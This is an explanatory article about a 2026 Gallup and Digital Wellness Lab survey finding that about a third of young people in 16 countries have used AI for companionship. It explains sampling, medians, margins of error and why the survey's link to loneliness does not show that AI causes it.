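# The 2026 Gallup and Digital Wellness Lab report on friendship and AI companionship among young people

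## What the report is and the ideas needed to read it

On 17 November 2026 the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published *Friendship in an Online-Offline World: Digital Life, Connection and Wellbeing*, a survey of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Its most quoted finding is that 33 percent of young people use artificial intelligence for companionship. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media, reports that 82 percent had used it to look up information and 68 percent had asked it for advice. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), a staff report on a local news site in New York State, gives a median across the countries of 93 percent who have a close in-person friend and 37 percent who have a close friend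 they know only through the internet. The median is the middle value when the countries' results are put in order.

AI is one part of a wider study. Gallup's *Boston Children's Hospital - Pinterest Report Launch*, the web page that introduces the report, lists friendship online and in person first, then digital habits and "emerging AI companionship", and describes the study as looking at what these mean for loneliness and wellbeing. A further stage will look more closely at young people's own experiences, with results due in early 2027, according to Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper article.

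A survey that questions people once can directly measure whether they are lonely, but not whether AI made them lonely or took the place of their friends. The 33 percent figure therefore can't establish that AI has made young people lonely by replacing their friends, though that might be true of some of them.

### Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab

Gallup has polled public opinion for more than 90 years. It also advises employers on managing staff and conducts surveys for clients. Through the World Poll, its best-known international project, it has long experience asking people in many countries the same questions. Gallup's *State of the World's Emotional Health Report* (2026) used World Poll answers from adults in 97 countries.

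The Digital Wellness Lab, a research group at Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard Medical School, contributes expertise on children and media. It studies how digital media affect people from birth to young adulthood. Its founder and director is Michael Rich, a pediatrician and associate professor at Harvard Medical School, and its executive director is Cori Stott. According to the Lab's *Our Mission*, it grew in March 2021 out of the Center on Media and Child Health, which Rich set up at the hospital in 2003.

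Rich also co-directs a clinic at the hospital for young people whose use of games, social media or other interactive media has become a problem. The Lab runs many surveys, which are one way to learn about the people a clinic doesn't usually see.

The Digital Wellness Lab conducts three to five "Pulse Surveys" a year, using national samples of parents and teenagers. It aims to report results within weeks, while academic research often takes years. An early survey, released when the Lab launched, covered families' digital habits during the year of pandemic lockdowns, as BioSpace's *Boston Children’s Hospital Launches Digital Wellness Lab as Global Resource* reported. Later surveys covered social video gaming, school phone rules and teenagers' opinions of AI.

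The Gallup project builds on two recent Pulse Surveys. In summer 2025 the Digital Wellness Lab asked nearly 1,600 US teenagers where they felt they belonged. In its report, *Where Teens Find Belonging* (2025), the Lab described their online and offline lives as deeply interconnected and concluded that digital spaces extend in-person connection more than they replace it. For *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026), Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues surveyed about 2,850 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France in November and December 2025. Everyone in that sample had already used an AI chatbot, so the percentages apply only to teenage chatbot users. The survey with Gallup combines the two subjects, friendship and AI, and covers more countries and a somewhat older group.

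The Pinterest Impact Fund supported the report. Pinterest runs a social platform, so it has an interest in how the public judges time spent online, though its interest in the AI companionship figure is less obvious. The Lab takes donations from technology, entertainment and healthcare companies. It says that it does no research for hire, accepts no money that could compromise its independence and endorses no products. Readers can't check from outside whether it follows these policies, but they can look for bias in the survey's questions and sample, which is a better safeguard.

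### What AI companionship covers

AI companionship here means using an AI system for company or friendship, regardless of the product.

A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, is designed to act as a friend or partner. It gives the user a character with a name and a personality, and its main purpose is conversation with that character. A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a tool for almost anything that involves text. The same student may use it for a chemistry assignment and later to talk about a quarrel with her sister, perhaps in the same conversation. Whether the second use counts as companionship depends on what she wanted from it, which she may not be sure of herself.

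Researchers differ on what counts as AI companionship. The nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed American teenagers about "AI companions" in spring 2025. The Express Tribune's *One-third of teens reportedly use AI for friendship or romantic chat* (2025) gave Character.AI and Replika as examples and mentioned that people also use general tools this way. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University in North Carolina, uses "AI companion users" to mean adults who have used large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, for social, emotional or personal purposes. Bickham and colleagues defined "AI chatbots" broadly enough to include both ChatGPT and Character.AI, then asked how often teenagers used them to socialize. Two surveys that each report a figure of one third may therefore be counting quite different groups of people.

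People find company in chatbots partly because chatbots reply within seconds at any hour and can bring up things users told them earlier. For each reply, the model processes what the user has typed so far in the conversation. Many products also store notes from earlier conversations and feed them into later ones. A user who mentioned an exam on Monday may therefore get a question about it on Thursday, which to the user looks a lot like being remembered by a friend.

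The third thing is warmth. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and pleasant, so users normally get a sympathetic reply to bad news. At least two thirds of the teenagers whom Bickham and colleagues surveyed described a chatbot they often used as "warm", and about three quarters of those in the United States and France called it "nonjudgmental". The lack of judgment may matter more than the warmth, because a chatbot has no classmates with whom to share a user's embarrassing moments. KRDO's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’* describes a high school student who told Alison Lee, a researcher at the nonprofit The Rithm Project, that nobody dances at prom anymore because sooner or later a dancer looks stupid, someone films it, and the whole school sees the clip.

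These same features worry people. Futurism, reporting on a safety assessment by Common Sense Media and a Stanford University lab, listed among its concerns that nobody knows how "agreeable, always-on" companions might affect developing minds. A friend sometimes gets tired, disagrees, or wants to talk about his own bad day. Putting up with that is arguably a large part of friendship, and a teenager who gets used to company without it could find people harder to get along with afterwards. Or the teenager could rehearse a difficult conversation with the chatbot and then handle it better with the friend. Both effects are plausible, and each probably happens to some teenagers.

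A good rating for an AI companion may not mean the same thing as a good rating for a friend. According to Gault, the report's researchers advised caution in comparing the two, because young people may expect different things from an AI companion than from a person.

### What researchers mean by loneliness

Researchers define loneliness as the felt gap between the relationships a person has and the ones they want. Unlike being alone, which other people can observe, loneliness can only be reported by the person who feels it.

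Loneliness and a lack of company often occur separately. A first-year student in a crowded dormitory may have people to eat with every evening and still be very lonely if there is nobody she could tell that her parents are separating. A man who spends most weekends fishing by himself may not be lonely at all. Diplomatic Courier made the same observation about an earlier international study by Gallup and the technology company Meta: people can report plenty of social connection and still be lonely, or report little and not be lonely, although loneliness is more common among people with less connection.

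A survey can find both that nearly everyone has a close in-person friend and that many of the same people are lonely, because loneliness is a gap between the relationships people want and those they have, and counting friends measures only what they have.

Under this definition, loneliness can fall because a person gets more of what they want from relationships, or because they come to want less. If a chatbot user reports feeling less lonely after some months, the conversations may have given him something he was missing, or he may have stopped hoping for anything better, which most parents would consider bad. His loneliness score would be the same in either case. Loneliness can also grow with no change in a person's friendships, for instance if an endlessly patient chatbot makes ordinary friends seem inattentive. Loneliness scores can still be useful, but they need to be read together with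 what people do with their time.

### Association, selection, substitution and supplement

Suppose a survey of a small town finds that people who keep the television on all evening are lonelier than people who don't. This is an association, meaning that two things occur together more often than they would by chance. It is useful because a neighbour who wanted to visit lonely people could start with the houses where the television stays on. But the finding doesn't explain the pattern, and several explanations would fit.

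One possible explanation is selection, meaning that people watch television because they are already lonely. A widower, for example, might turn it on because his flat is too quiet. If everybody in the town were like him, taking the televisions away would not make anyone less lonely, and might make some people feel worse.

Another idea is substitution, where an activity replaces time with people. Suppose a woman used to play cards with friends on Thursdays and now stays in to watch a television series. Television has become a substitute for seeing her friends. Her sister still goes to the card game and watches the same series late at night, when she would have been alone anyway. For the sister, television is a supplement, because it doesn't reduce her time with people.

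More than one of these ideas can apply at once, because they answer different questions. Selection concerns who starts watching television, while substitution and supplement concern how watching affects the rest of the evening. The widower might start watching because he is lonely and then, a year later, turn down an invitation because his programme is on. Selection and substitution would then both be happening, each reinforcing the other. A survey taken only once would show that he is lonely and watches television, but not how that came about.

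A separate cause may also explain the link between watching a lot of television and seeing few friends. For example, working night shifts could lead people to do both. Researchers deal with this by comparing night workers with other night workers, and people who live alone with others who live alone. The association that remains is called an adjusted association. It is better evidence than the raw figure, but it can only account for what the survey measured, so it can't remove the effect of shyness if nobody asked about shyness.

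The amount of time lost doesn't determine how people feel, either. The woman who gave up her card game may never have liked the other players much. Her sister, who gave up nothing, may find her own friends dull compared with the warm group of friends on the screen.

Young people who use AI for companionship report more loneliness, but the researchers, quoted by Gault, say they can't tell from their findings whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the pattern. They are equally cautious about whether AI companionship adds to human relationships or replaces them. Lonely people certainly do turn to AI in some cases. A 13-year-old boy in Brazil told Bickham and colleagues that his parents work a lot and that he has no friends, so he asks the AI for help, though we can't tell from his answer how common his situation is.

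AI can replace time with other people even when the user isn't looking for company. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, point out that people now turn to AI assistants for many things they used to get from each other or do together. A student who asks ChatGPT to explain a maths problem instead of asking a classmate misses the chat that would have come with the explanation. This isn't AI companionship, so a question about companionship won't capture it. AI could also have the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues raise the possibility that it makes users more efficient, and a student who finishes homework twenty minutes sooner could spend that time with friends.

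## How the survey was done and what the 33 percent measures

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab surveyed 15,925 people in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August 2026, or about 995 per country if they split the sample evenly. Press accounts name twelve of the countries. Век lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Japan, Poland, Italy and Spain, and Gault adds Canada, Brazil and Australia. Parolari (2026) adds Argentina in *Generación Z e inteligencia artificial*, an article for the Spanish-language edition of the technology site Gizmodo.

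Ten of the twelve are wealthy countries. Most of the world's young people live in Asia and Africa, and Japan is the only one of the twelve in either. The other four countries may widen the range somewhat, but "young people around the world" is still too broad a description of the participants.

"Generation Z", the term in Parolari's headline, is also too broad. Researchers often use it for people born from 1997 to 2012, who were roughly 14 to 29 in the summer of 2026. The survey covers only those aged 15 to 22 and leaves out everyone from 23 to 29, many of whom have full-time jobs or live with a partner. Even the surveyed range is wide, since it includes both schoolchildren who live with their parents and adults who pay their own rent.

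The season may have affected some answers. American schools were on holiday for most of the fieldwork, while schools in Australia and Argentina, where it was winter, were open for most of it. The questions on how often people use AI covered the past month, judging by a passage from the researchers that Gault quotes. An American student answering in late July might report less AI use than she would in October, when she has homework, and she might also feel lonelier with her school friends away. The season should have less effect on answers about whether someone has ever used AI for company.

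### How Gallup found its respondents

Gallup surveyed nonprobability samples online in 14 of the countries and interviewed probability samples face to face in the other two, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate*. Gault describes the whole study as online, which is right for most of the countries.

In a probability sample, researchers pick people by chance, and everyone in the population has a known probability of selection. For face-to-face surveys, they usually draw neighbourhoods at random, then homes within each neighbourhood, then one person in each home. A nonprobability online sample normally comes from a panel, a large pool of people who have signed up with a survey company to answer questionnaires for small payments. The company invites members until it has enough people of each age and sex. Nobody knows how likely any given person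 was to be selected, and someone who never joined a panel probably had no chance.

Survey researchers correct an unbalanced sample by weighting it. If women make up 60 percent of a sample but half of the population, each woman's answers get a weight of 0.83 and each man's get 1.25. The press accounts don't describe Gallup's weights, but weighting can only correct for traits that researchers know for the population as well as for the sample. Governments publish figures on age, sex and region, but not on how many teenagers enjoy trying new things online.

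That gap could affect the 33 percent figure. Suppose half of a country's young people are keen on new technology and 40 percent of them have used AI for companionship, compared with 20 percent of the rest. The true national figure is then 30 percent. If keen people make up 65 percent of the panel, the survey result will be 33 percent, because 0.65 × 40 + 0.35 × 20 = 33. The result would be 3 points too high even if the sample matched the population by age and sex, and questioning ten times as many people from the same panel wouldn't correct the error.

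People who are offline can't join an online panel. If a tenth of a country's young people were offline and 5 percent of that group had ever used AI for company, 33 percent among those online would mean about 30 percent overall. In Germany or Japan, much less than a tenth are offline, so the effect would be hard to notice. Pollsters usually pay for face-to-face interviews where an online panel would miss too many people, which is probably why Gallup used them in two countries.

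Both of these errors would make the 33 percent too high. It could also be too low, for instance if the most withdrawn teenagers use chatbots a lot and never answer surveys. An overestimate seems more likely, though probably by a few points rather than by half.

Mixing two methods creates a separate problem because people may answer the same question differently online and with an interviewer. The National Bureau of Economic Research paper *Declining Youth Well-being in 167 UN Countries* examined the Global Flourishing survey, which covered 22 countries in 2022–2024 by telephone and online. Wellbeing rose with age among people who answered online and fell with age among those who answered by telephone, so the same survey could support opposite conclusions about whether young people are worse off than older people.

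One possible reason is that people admit to unhappiness more readily when nobody is listening. A girl interviewed in her family's living room might also prefer not to mention that she talks to a chatbot as a friend. If so, the two countries surveyed face to face would show less loneliness and less AI companionship than an online survey would have found. This would greatly affect a comparison of either country with, say, Canada, but would affect the 33 percent much less because of how the researchers combined the countries.

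### The median across countries

The 33 percent is a median across the 16 countries, as Parolari makes clear. If 20, 26, 33, 37 and 46 percent of young people in five imaginary countries had used AI for companionship, the median would be 33, the third of the five values, and the average would be 32.4. If a bad translation in the last country led people to misunderstand the question and the result there was 80 percent, the average would jump to 39.2 but the median would stay at 33. With 16 countries, the median is the midpoint between the eighth and ninth values. Two unusual countries can't distort the median much because they can shift the middle of the ranking by a place or two at most.

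The 33 percent is a median across countries, so it doesn't account for population. For example, Parolari gives 46 percent for Australia and 26 percent for the United States, and the midpoint between them is 36 percent. But the United States has roughly twelve times as many people, so pooling the young people of both countries would give about 28 percent. The 33 percent therefore describes a typical country in the survey. The share among all the young people of the 16 countries together could be several points higher or lower, depending mostly on the largest countries.

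Subtracting one median from another can also mislead. Half of the daily AI users in the survey had used AI for companionship, against 35 percent of weekly users. If both figures are medians across countries, the gap in a typical country may not be 15 points. For example, three countries could have rates of 40, 50 and 60 percent among daily users and 35, 20 and 50 percent among weekly users. The medians would be 50 and 35, but the gaps within the countries would be 5, 30 and 10 points, with a median of 10. Daily users would still have the higher rate in all three countries.

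### How precise the figures are

Even a perfectly random sample differs from the population by luck, and the size of this sampling error is easy to work out. When a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people give some answer, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

The factor of 1.96 makes the margin wide enough that about 95 of every 100 such samples would give a result within that margin of the true figure. For a result of 33 percent among 995 people, the formula gives a margin of 2.9 points, so the country's true figure could easily be anywhere from 30 to 36 percent.

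The margin is wider for questions that concern only the people who use AI for companionship. In a country where 33 percent of respondents do so, this group has about 328 people. The same formula gives a margin of 5.1 points for a result of 33 percent within the group and 5.4 points for 50 percent. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a group one-third as large has a margin about 1.7 times as wide.

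Comparing two countries combines the uncertainty of both. For full national samples, a difference of less than about 4 points could be due to chance. Australia, at 46 percent, and Japan, at 45, are tied by this standard, while the 11-point gap between Spain and the United States is far too large to be chance. For questions put only to companionship users, two countries need to differ by about 7 points. The ratings that Gault reports differ by much more than that, since nearly half of the Australians who used AI this way rated the relationship highly, compared with only 12 percent of the Poles.

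Weighting makes all these margins somewhat wider, because some people's answers count for more than others'. If weighting reduced the effective sample size by a third, which wouldn't be unusual, the 2.9-point margin would become about 3.6 points. But the median across the countries is more precise than any single country's result. Its sampling error should be between one and two points, depending on how closely the countries' results cluster around the middle.

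The margin-of-error formula strictly applies only to random samples, which Gallup had in two countries. For the other fourteen, the margins cover only the error due to chance, not any bias in the panels. "About a third" is a precise enough summary of the result, and a future survey that finds 30 or 36 percent won't by itself show that anything has changed.

### Whether the 33 percent covers everyone

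The 33 percent could be a share of all respondents or only of those who use AI. Parolari describes it as a share of the young people surveyed, and Gault also refers to "respondents" when he gives the figures for how people use AI.

The other published numbers fit this reading. The overall figure of 33 percent is lower than the figures for daily users (50 percent) and weekly users (35 percent), so a fairly large group who use AI less often, or never, must be pulling it down. For example, if 30 out of 100 young people use AI daily, 35 weekly and 35 less often or never, then 15 of the daily users and about 12 of the weekly users have used it for companionship. To reach 33, about 6 of the remaining 35 must have done so too. That is roughly one in six, which is believable for a group that includes people who have never used a chatbot.

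This arithmetic doesn't prove that the 33 percent is a share of all young people, because slightly different numbers would work with the non-users left out. But the difference would be small. If Gallup had counted only AI users, and one young person in ten never used AI, then 33 percent of users would be about 30 percent of all young people.

The 50 percent is the share of daily AI users who have used AI for companionship at least once. "Daily" refers to how often they use AI for any purpose, so the figure would include a student who asks ChatGPT about her homework every evening and once spent an hour telling it about a breakup. Concluding that half of daily users turn to AI for company every day would be a more serious misreading.

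### "Used", "has" and "relies on"

Parolari describes the 33 percent most specifically, as respondents who had at some time used AI as a social companion or friend. *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (SecurityLab, 2026), an article on a Russian cybersecurity news site, reports that 33 percent use AI for friendly conversation. Gault writes in his first paragraph that 33 percent "said they had an AI companion", and later that 33 percent "used it as a companion".

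The second version is much closer to what Parolari describes. "Having" a companion suggests an ongoing relationship, probably with a particular character in a companion app. A boy who enjoyed chatting with Gemini on a dull train journey last year has used AI for company, but he wouldn't say he has an AI companion. The 33 percent includes both people like him and people who talk to the same Replika character every night, and it doesn't show how many there are of each. Because the question covers any time in the past, the figure also includes people who tried this once and disliked it.

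The stronger claim spread beyond Gault's article. The technology forum Slashdot, in *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), reposted his opening paragraph the same day, including the sentence about having an AI companion. SecurityLab asked in its headline what is wrong with the generation that chose a language model to talk to, though about two thirds of the young people Gallup surveyed had never used AI as a companion.

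The 33 percent includes people who have used AI for companionship only once, so it doesn't show how many rely on it, in the sense that they would be worse off without it. Most of these people also appear to have close friends. Only about 7 percent of respondents lack a close in-person friend, so even if all of them had used AI for companionship, they would make up about a fifth of the 33 percent. At least roughly four fifths of the people who have used AI for companionship therefore have a close in-person friend. (This is approximate because it treats medians as ordinary percentages.) Some of them may still depend on a chatbot, since a person can have friends and tell none of them what is wrong.

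The 33 percent figure may leave out some young people who talk to AI about personal troubles. The shares who used AI for information, advice and companionship were 82, 68 and 33 percent, so respondents could report more than one use. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make up with her best friend might think of this only as advice. She would then not be counted in the 33 percent, even though she got much the same thing from the conversation as a user who called it company. To estimate how many young people bring personal troubles to AI, we would need to know what the 68 percent asked for advice about.

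Translation adds some noise. The twelve named countries have eight main languages between them, and words for "friend" and "companion" don't match well across languages. Many Germans reserve *Freund* for a few close people, while Americans may call someone a friend after one evening together. If the questionnaire used such words, a German and an American with identical habits could give different answers. The size of this effect is hard to guess, but it is a reason to be careful with differences between countries, even those too large to be due to chance.

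This survey is also easy to confuse with another that came out two months earlier. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes research in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third of the respondents said they *have* an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in the software than in some friends or relatives. Neither is a finding of the Gallup survey, though the two headline numbers are nearly the same.

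### Pinterest's part and the next stage

The evidence for the Pinterest Impact Fund's support is the New York staff report. Gallup's launch page for the survey report also has Pinterest's name in its title, but that could mean anything from paying for the research to hosting an event. In 2023, Pinterest and the Digital Wellness Lab launched the Inspired Internet Pledge, which asks technology companies to make the internet healthier for young people.

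The Lab's policy against doing research for hire is a reason to think that Pinterest didn't dictate the results. But a sponsor can also influence a study more mildly, for example by showing more interest in some questions than others. The finding most open to this concern is probably that watching short videos was the only online activity in the survey associated with lower life evaluations after adjustment. Gault associates this kind of scrolling mostly with TikTok and Instagram, which compete with Pinterest for young people's time. Pinterest would therefore have reason to welcome the finding, though that doesn't make it wrong.

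The next stage of the project, due in early 2027, could clear up much of the uncertainty about wording. Researchers could ask people who have used AI as a companion which product they used, how often they used it this way, whether they still do, and what they would otherwise have done with the time.

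## Who uses AI for companionship

In the survey, 82 percent of young people had used AI for information, 68 percent for advice and 33 percent for companionship, the least common of the three uses Gault lists. Many of those who have used AI for companionship probably started by using it for information, since a chatbot they installed for schoolwork is still on their phone when they have a bad evening.

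Advice lies somewhere between the other two. More than 30 percent of the teenage chatbot users whom Bickham and colleagues surveyed in the United States and Brazil frequently asked AI for advice on topics such as health and planning for college, while in France only 10 to 15 percent frequently did so on any topic. Planning for college can mean comparing fees, but it can also mean worrying about leaving home, which is close to what a teenager might tell a friend. At least half of the teenagers in each country had also asked parents, friends or other adults about the same topics, according to the Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*, a summary of the same survey. AI advice therefore seems mostly to add to what young people hear from others. The same may not be true of companionship, because it is normal to ask a second person for advice, but an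 evening spent talking to a chatbot can't also be spent with a friend.

### Daily users and everyone else

Half of the young people who use AI daily have used it for companionship, compared with 33 percent of all young people. The implied rate among those who don't use AI daily depends on how many daily users there are. If 30 percent of young people use AI daily, they account for 15 of the 33 percentage points. The other 18 points must come from the remaining 70 percent, which means about 26 percent of that group have used AI for companionship. The table shows the same calculation for a smaller and a larger share of daily users.

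| Share who use AI daily | Companionship among everyone else | Daily users as a share of all who have used AI for companionship |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 30% |
| 30% | 26% | 45% |
| 40% | 22% | 61% |

These figures are approximate because the published ones are medians across countries, but the middle column changes little with the number of daily users. Between a fifth and three tenths of young people who don't use AI daily have used it for companionship. Unless at least a third of young people use AI daily, most of those who have used it for companionship are not daily users. The typical person in the 33 percent may well use a chatbot a few times a week or less.

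Half of daily AI users had used AI for companionship, compared with 35 percent of weekly users. The survey counted anyone who had ever done so, and daily users have seven times as many chances to try it as weekly users. But if the 35 percent came from 52 weekly sessions, each equally likely to involve companionship, 365 daily sessions would raise the figure to about 95 percent, far above the 50 percent the survey found. Many of the daily users who had never used AI this way must have had hundreds of chances. People seem to differ a lot in whether they want companionship from AI at all, and using AI more often doesn't change that for everybody.

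Companionship could also lead to daily use, since someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot in the evening has a reason to open it every day.

Daily users are more likely to have tried AI for companionship, and they also tend to be more attached to it. In the US part of the Digital Wellness Lab's teenage survey, 49 percent of daily users had developed a close relationship with their chatbot, 51 percent had had real emotional conversations with it, and 46 percent thought of it as a real person. The figures for less frequent users were less than half as high. The gaps were similar in Brazil and somewhat smaller in France. Daily users were also far more likely to find chatting with AI easier than talking to a real person. This is arguably more worrying than the other findings, because a teenager can be fond of a chatbot without finding people harder to talk to.

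### Differences between countries

Gault reports that about 20 percent of young people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada use AI daily, compared with about 35 percent in Japan and Italy and almost 40 percent in Brazil. In the three English-speaking countries, nearly half had never used AI or had used it no more than a few times in the past month.

The use of AI for companionship varies almost as much as overall AI use. Parolari's figures for companionship are 46 percent for Australia, 45 percent for Japan and 26 percent for the United States. Japan is ahead of the United States on both measures, but young Japanese people's higher overall use may not explain why more of them use AI for companionship.

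Frequency of use can explain only part of Japan's result. Suppose that in every country 50 percent of daily users and 35 percent of weekly users had used AI for companionship. With 35 percent of its young people using AI daily, Japan would reach about 40 percent even if all the others used it weekly, which they surely don't. The real figure is 5 points higher. Young people in Japan therefore seem more inclined to use AI for company than equally frequent users elsewhere, or more inclined to describe their use that way, since the question had to be translated.

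The three countries in the teenage survey also differ in what teenagers use chatbots for. Bickham and colleagues asked chatbot users how often they used chatbots to "socialize" for companionship, and 34 percent in Brazil, 30 percent in the United States and 13 percent in France said often or almost always. Brazilian teenagers were much more likely than Americans to use chatbots daily (46 percent compared with 36 percent), but only slightly more likely to use them frequently for companionship. Much of the Brazilians' additional use went into learning and exploring. For example, 68 percent of them frequently used chatbots to discover new topics, compared with 42 percent of the Americans.

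The American figures in the two surveys don't fit together well. Bickham and colleagues found that 30 percent of teenage chatbot users *frequently* used chatbots for companionship, while in the Gallup survey only 26 percent of Americans aged 15 to 22 had *ever* used AI this way. Even if a fifth of American teenagers had never used a chatbot, 30 percent of the rest would be 24 percent of all teenagers, so nearly everyone who had ever tried AI companionship would have to be doing it often. The younger age group and the time of year could explain some of this, but the wording probably matters too. A teenager who jokes around with a chatbot might say he socializes with it but not call it a companion. Differences of a few points between countries or surveys shouldn't be given much weight when wording can change the result this much.

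### Gender, age and money

Press coverage of the Gallup survey breaks down the use of AI for companionship by country and frequency, but not by gender, age or income. Such a breakdown should be possible, because the researchers collected this information. They accounted for gender, age and how urban a respondent's area was when they studied who has no close friends, and *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* reports that household finances were among the strongest correlates of wellbeing.

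The closest evidence on gender concerns American teenagers, among whom boys are more inclined to use AI socially. According to the Digital Wellness Lab's summary, 46 percent of boys thought chatbots could serve as a friend, compared with 33 percent of girls, and 40 percent of boys frequently used them to role-play social scenarios, compared with 23 percent of girls.

Boys also use chatbots more often in general, with 42 percent using them daily against 30 percent of girls, but this explains little of the gap. Among American teenagers, 49 percent of daily users report a close relationship with a chatbot, compared with less than half that share of the rest. If boys and girls differed only in how many used chatbots daily, boys would lead on this measure by about 3 points, and by 6 at most. The gaps are 13 points on friendship and 17 on role-play. Those questions differ from the one about close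 relationships, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that American boys are more open to a chatbot as company than girls who use chatbots just as often.

Adults may be different. *사람보다 네가 더 좋아…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (김, 2026), a Korean news article about the Elon University survey, reports that American men and women were about equally likely to use chatbots for personal, emotional or social questions. Race and level of education made little difference either. Better-educated people tend to earn more, so this is weak evidence that money doesn't matter much among American adults. It is even weaker evidence about teenagers whose families can't pay for the activities where their classmates meet. The gender gap among teenagers could disappear with age, or it could depend on what researchers ask about. Asking a chatbot a personal question is milder than regarding it as a friend, and teenage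 boys and girls might differ in how often they see chatbots as friends even if men and women are equally likely to ask them personal questions.

### How users rate the relationship

The survey asked people who had used AI for companionship to rate the relationship. Gault reports that nearly half of these users in Australia rated it high quality, compared with 12 percent in Poland. In most countries, medium was the most common rating.

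A medium rating is roughly what one would expect if many of these people had used AI for company only a few times, since people without a strong view tend to choose the middle answer.

The ratings come only from people who have used AI for companionship, so the share of all young people with a highly rated AI relationship is smaller. In Australia, it is nearly half of 46 percent, or a little over a fifth. If AI companionship were as common in Poland as in Australia, the share there would be about 6 percent.

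The contrast between Australia and Poland may partly reflect how people in the two countries use rating scales. Young Poles may give fewer top ratings to everything, including AI. If the same Polish respondents also gave their human friends unusually low ratings, the 12 percent would be weaker evidence of how they view AI in particular.

The researchers advise caution in comparing AI companions with human friends. According to Век, they found that 41 percent of young people rated their in-person friendship highly for support and closeness, and 26 percent did so for an online-only one. Next to these, the Australian figure of nearly half makes it look as if young Australians get more from chatbots than from their friends.

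The comparison fails mainly because, as the researchers point out, young people may expect different things from chatbots and friends. For example, a young woman might want only a kind reply from a chatbot at two in the morning, but expect a friend to remember her birthday as well. If the friend replies just as kindly but forgets her birthday, he lets her down, even though he has given her at least as much as the chatbot. She could honestly rate the chatbot higher and still be far more upset to lose the friend.

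The ratings of friends and of AI also come from different groups of people. Almost everyone has an in-person friend to rate, including people who are only friends with whoever sits near them in class. The AI ratings come from a minority who chose to try it and were probably more hopeful about it than the rest. The 41 percent is also a median across all the countries, and Australians may rate their human friends more highly.

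### Online-only friends and AI companionship

Young people who have online-only friends are more likely to use AI for companionship. This may be because both involve talking on a screen without meeting in person, so someone comfortable with one finds the other less strange. It may also be that people who lack company nearby look for it wherever they can.

The darker explanation, in its simplest form, can't apply to most of them. According to Век, only 4 percent of respondents had close digital friendships and no in-person friend, while 37 percent had an online-only friend. So roughly nine in ten people with online-only friends also have an in-person friend. They may still see that friend less than they would like, since 68 percent of young people with close online friends want more time with friends in person.

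The researchers acknowledge that the link between online-only friends and AI companionship could mean that AI supplements these friendships or substitutes for them. For example, a boy whose gaming friends live nine time zones away might use a chatbot as a supplement, talking to it when they are asleep. A girl who used to send her stories to an online friend every evening might now send most of them to a chatbot because it replies faster, making it partly a substitute. Both would tell Gallup that they have an online-only friend and have used AI for companionship, so the survey would count them the same way.

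If the girl replaced her online friend with AI entirely, the survey would count her as an AI user without an online-only friend. If this happened a lot, people who use AI for companionship would tend to have fewer online-only friends than others, but they have more. That is a modest reason to doubt that AI often replaces online friends entirely. AI could still be reducing the time young people spend with online friends, or with friends they see in person.

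## Loneliness among young people who use AI for companionship

Young people who have used AI for companionship report more loneliness than those who haven't, according to Gault. SecurityLab called this the most alarming result of the survey. It would be alarming if chatbots had caused the loneliness, but much less so if lonely teenagers had found something that helps a little. The researchers wrote that the survey "cannot determine whether young people turn to AI because they feel lonely". AI could also be affecting their social lives, or something else could explain the link.

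### How much lonelier the users are

Press accounts report that young people who use AI for companionship are lonelier, but not by how much, and the difference could be small. If 33 percent is roughly right for the whole sample, about 5,300 respondents had used AI for companionship and 10,700 had not. With groups that large, and about 30 percent of young people lonely, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 1.5 percentage points. The reported finding is therefore consistent with a gap as small as 2 points or as large as 20.

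In the same survey, Век reports, 42 percent of young people with very high digital attachment, meaning very strong ties to their devices and online life, were markedly lonely, compared with 20 percent of those with low attachment. This 22-point gap compares the two ends of a scale and leaves out everyone in the middle. The AI comparison splits all respondents into two groups, and puts people who tried AI companionship once together with people who talk to a chatbot every night. The loneliness gap for AI is therefore probably smaller than 22 points, though it could be larger for the nightly users.

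Any such percentage also depends on how researchers decide who is lonely. Some ask directly how often a person feels lonely, while others add up answers to several questions on feelings such as being left out. A boy who would not call himself lonely may still say he often feels left out. Researchers must also choose a cut-off, and counting everyone who is at least "sometimes" lonely gives a much higher rate than counting only those who are "often" lonely.

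The researchers adjusted some of their other findings for differences between respondents, but press accounts mention no adjustment for this one, so it is safest to treat it as a raw association. A raw comparison that pools 16 countries could show users as lonelier even if users and non-users within each country were equally lonely. This would happen if young people were lonelier in the countries where AI companionship is most common.

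### Loneliness before AI companionship was common

Almost half of people aged 18 to 24 surveyed in the winter of 2023–24 reported feeling lonely, compared with nearly 40 percent of all adults and about 30 percent of those aged 55 or older. Parker (2026) reported these findings in *Nearly half of young adults report loneliness in eight-country study*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, where researchers analysed responses from 7,997 adults in the United States, Brazil, France, Turkey, Nigeria, India, Indonesia and the Philippines.

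This rate isn't directly comparable with the Gallup figures, because it leaves out everyone under 18 and five of the eight countries aren't among those that press accounts name for the Gallup survey. But the fieldwork ended in February 2024, about fifteen months after the release of ChatGPT, when few young people can have spent long using a chatbot for company. Most of what makes young adults lonelier than older ones therefore probably predates the common use of AI for companionship.

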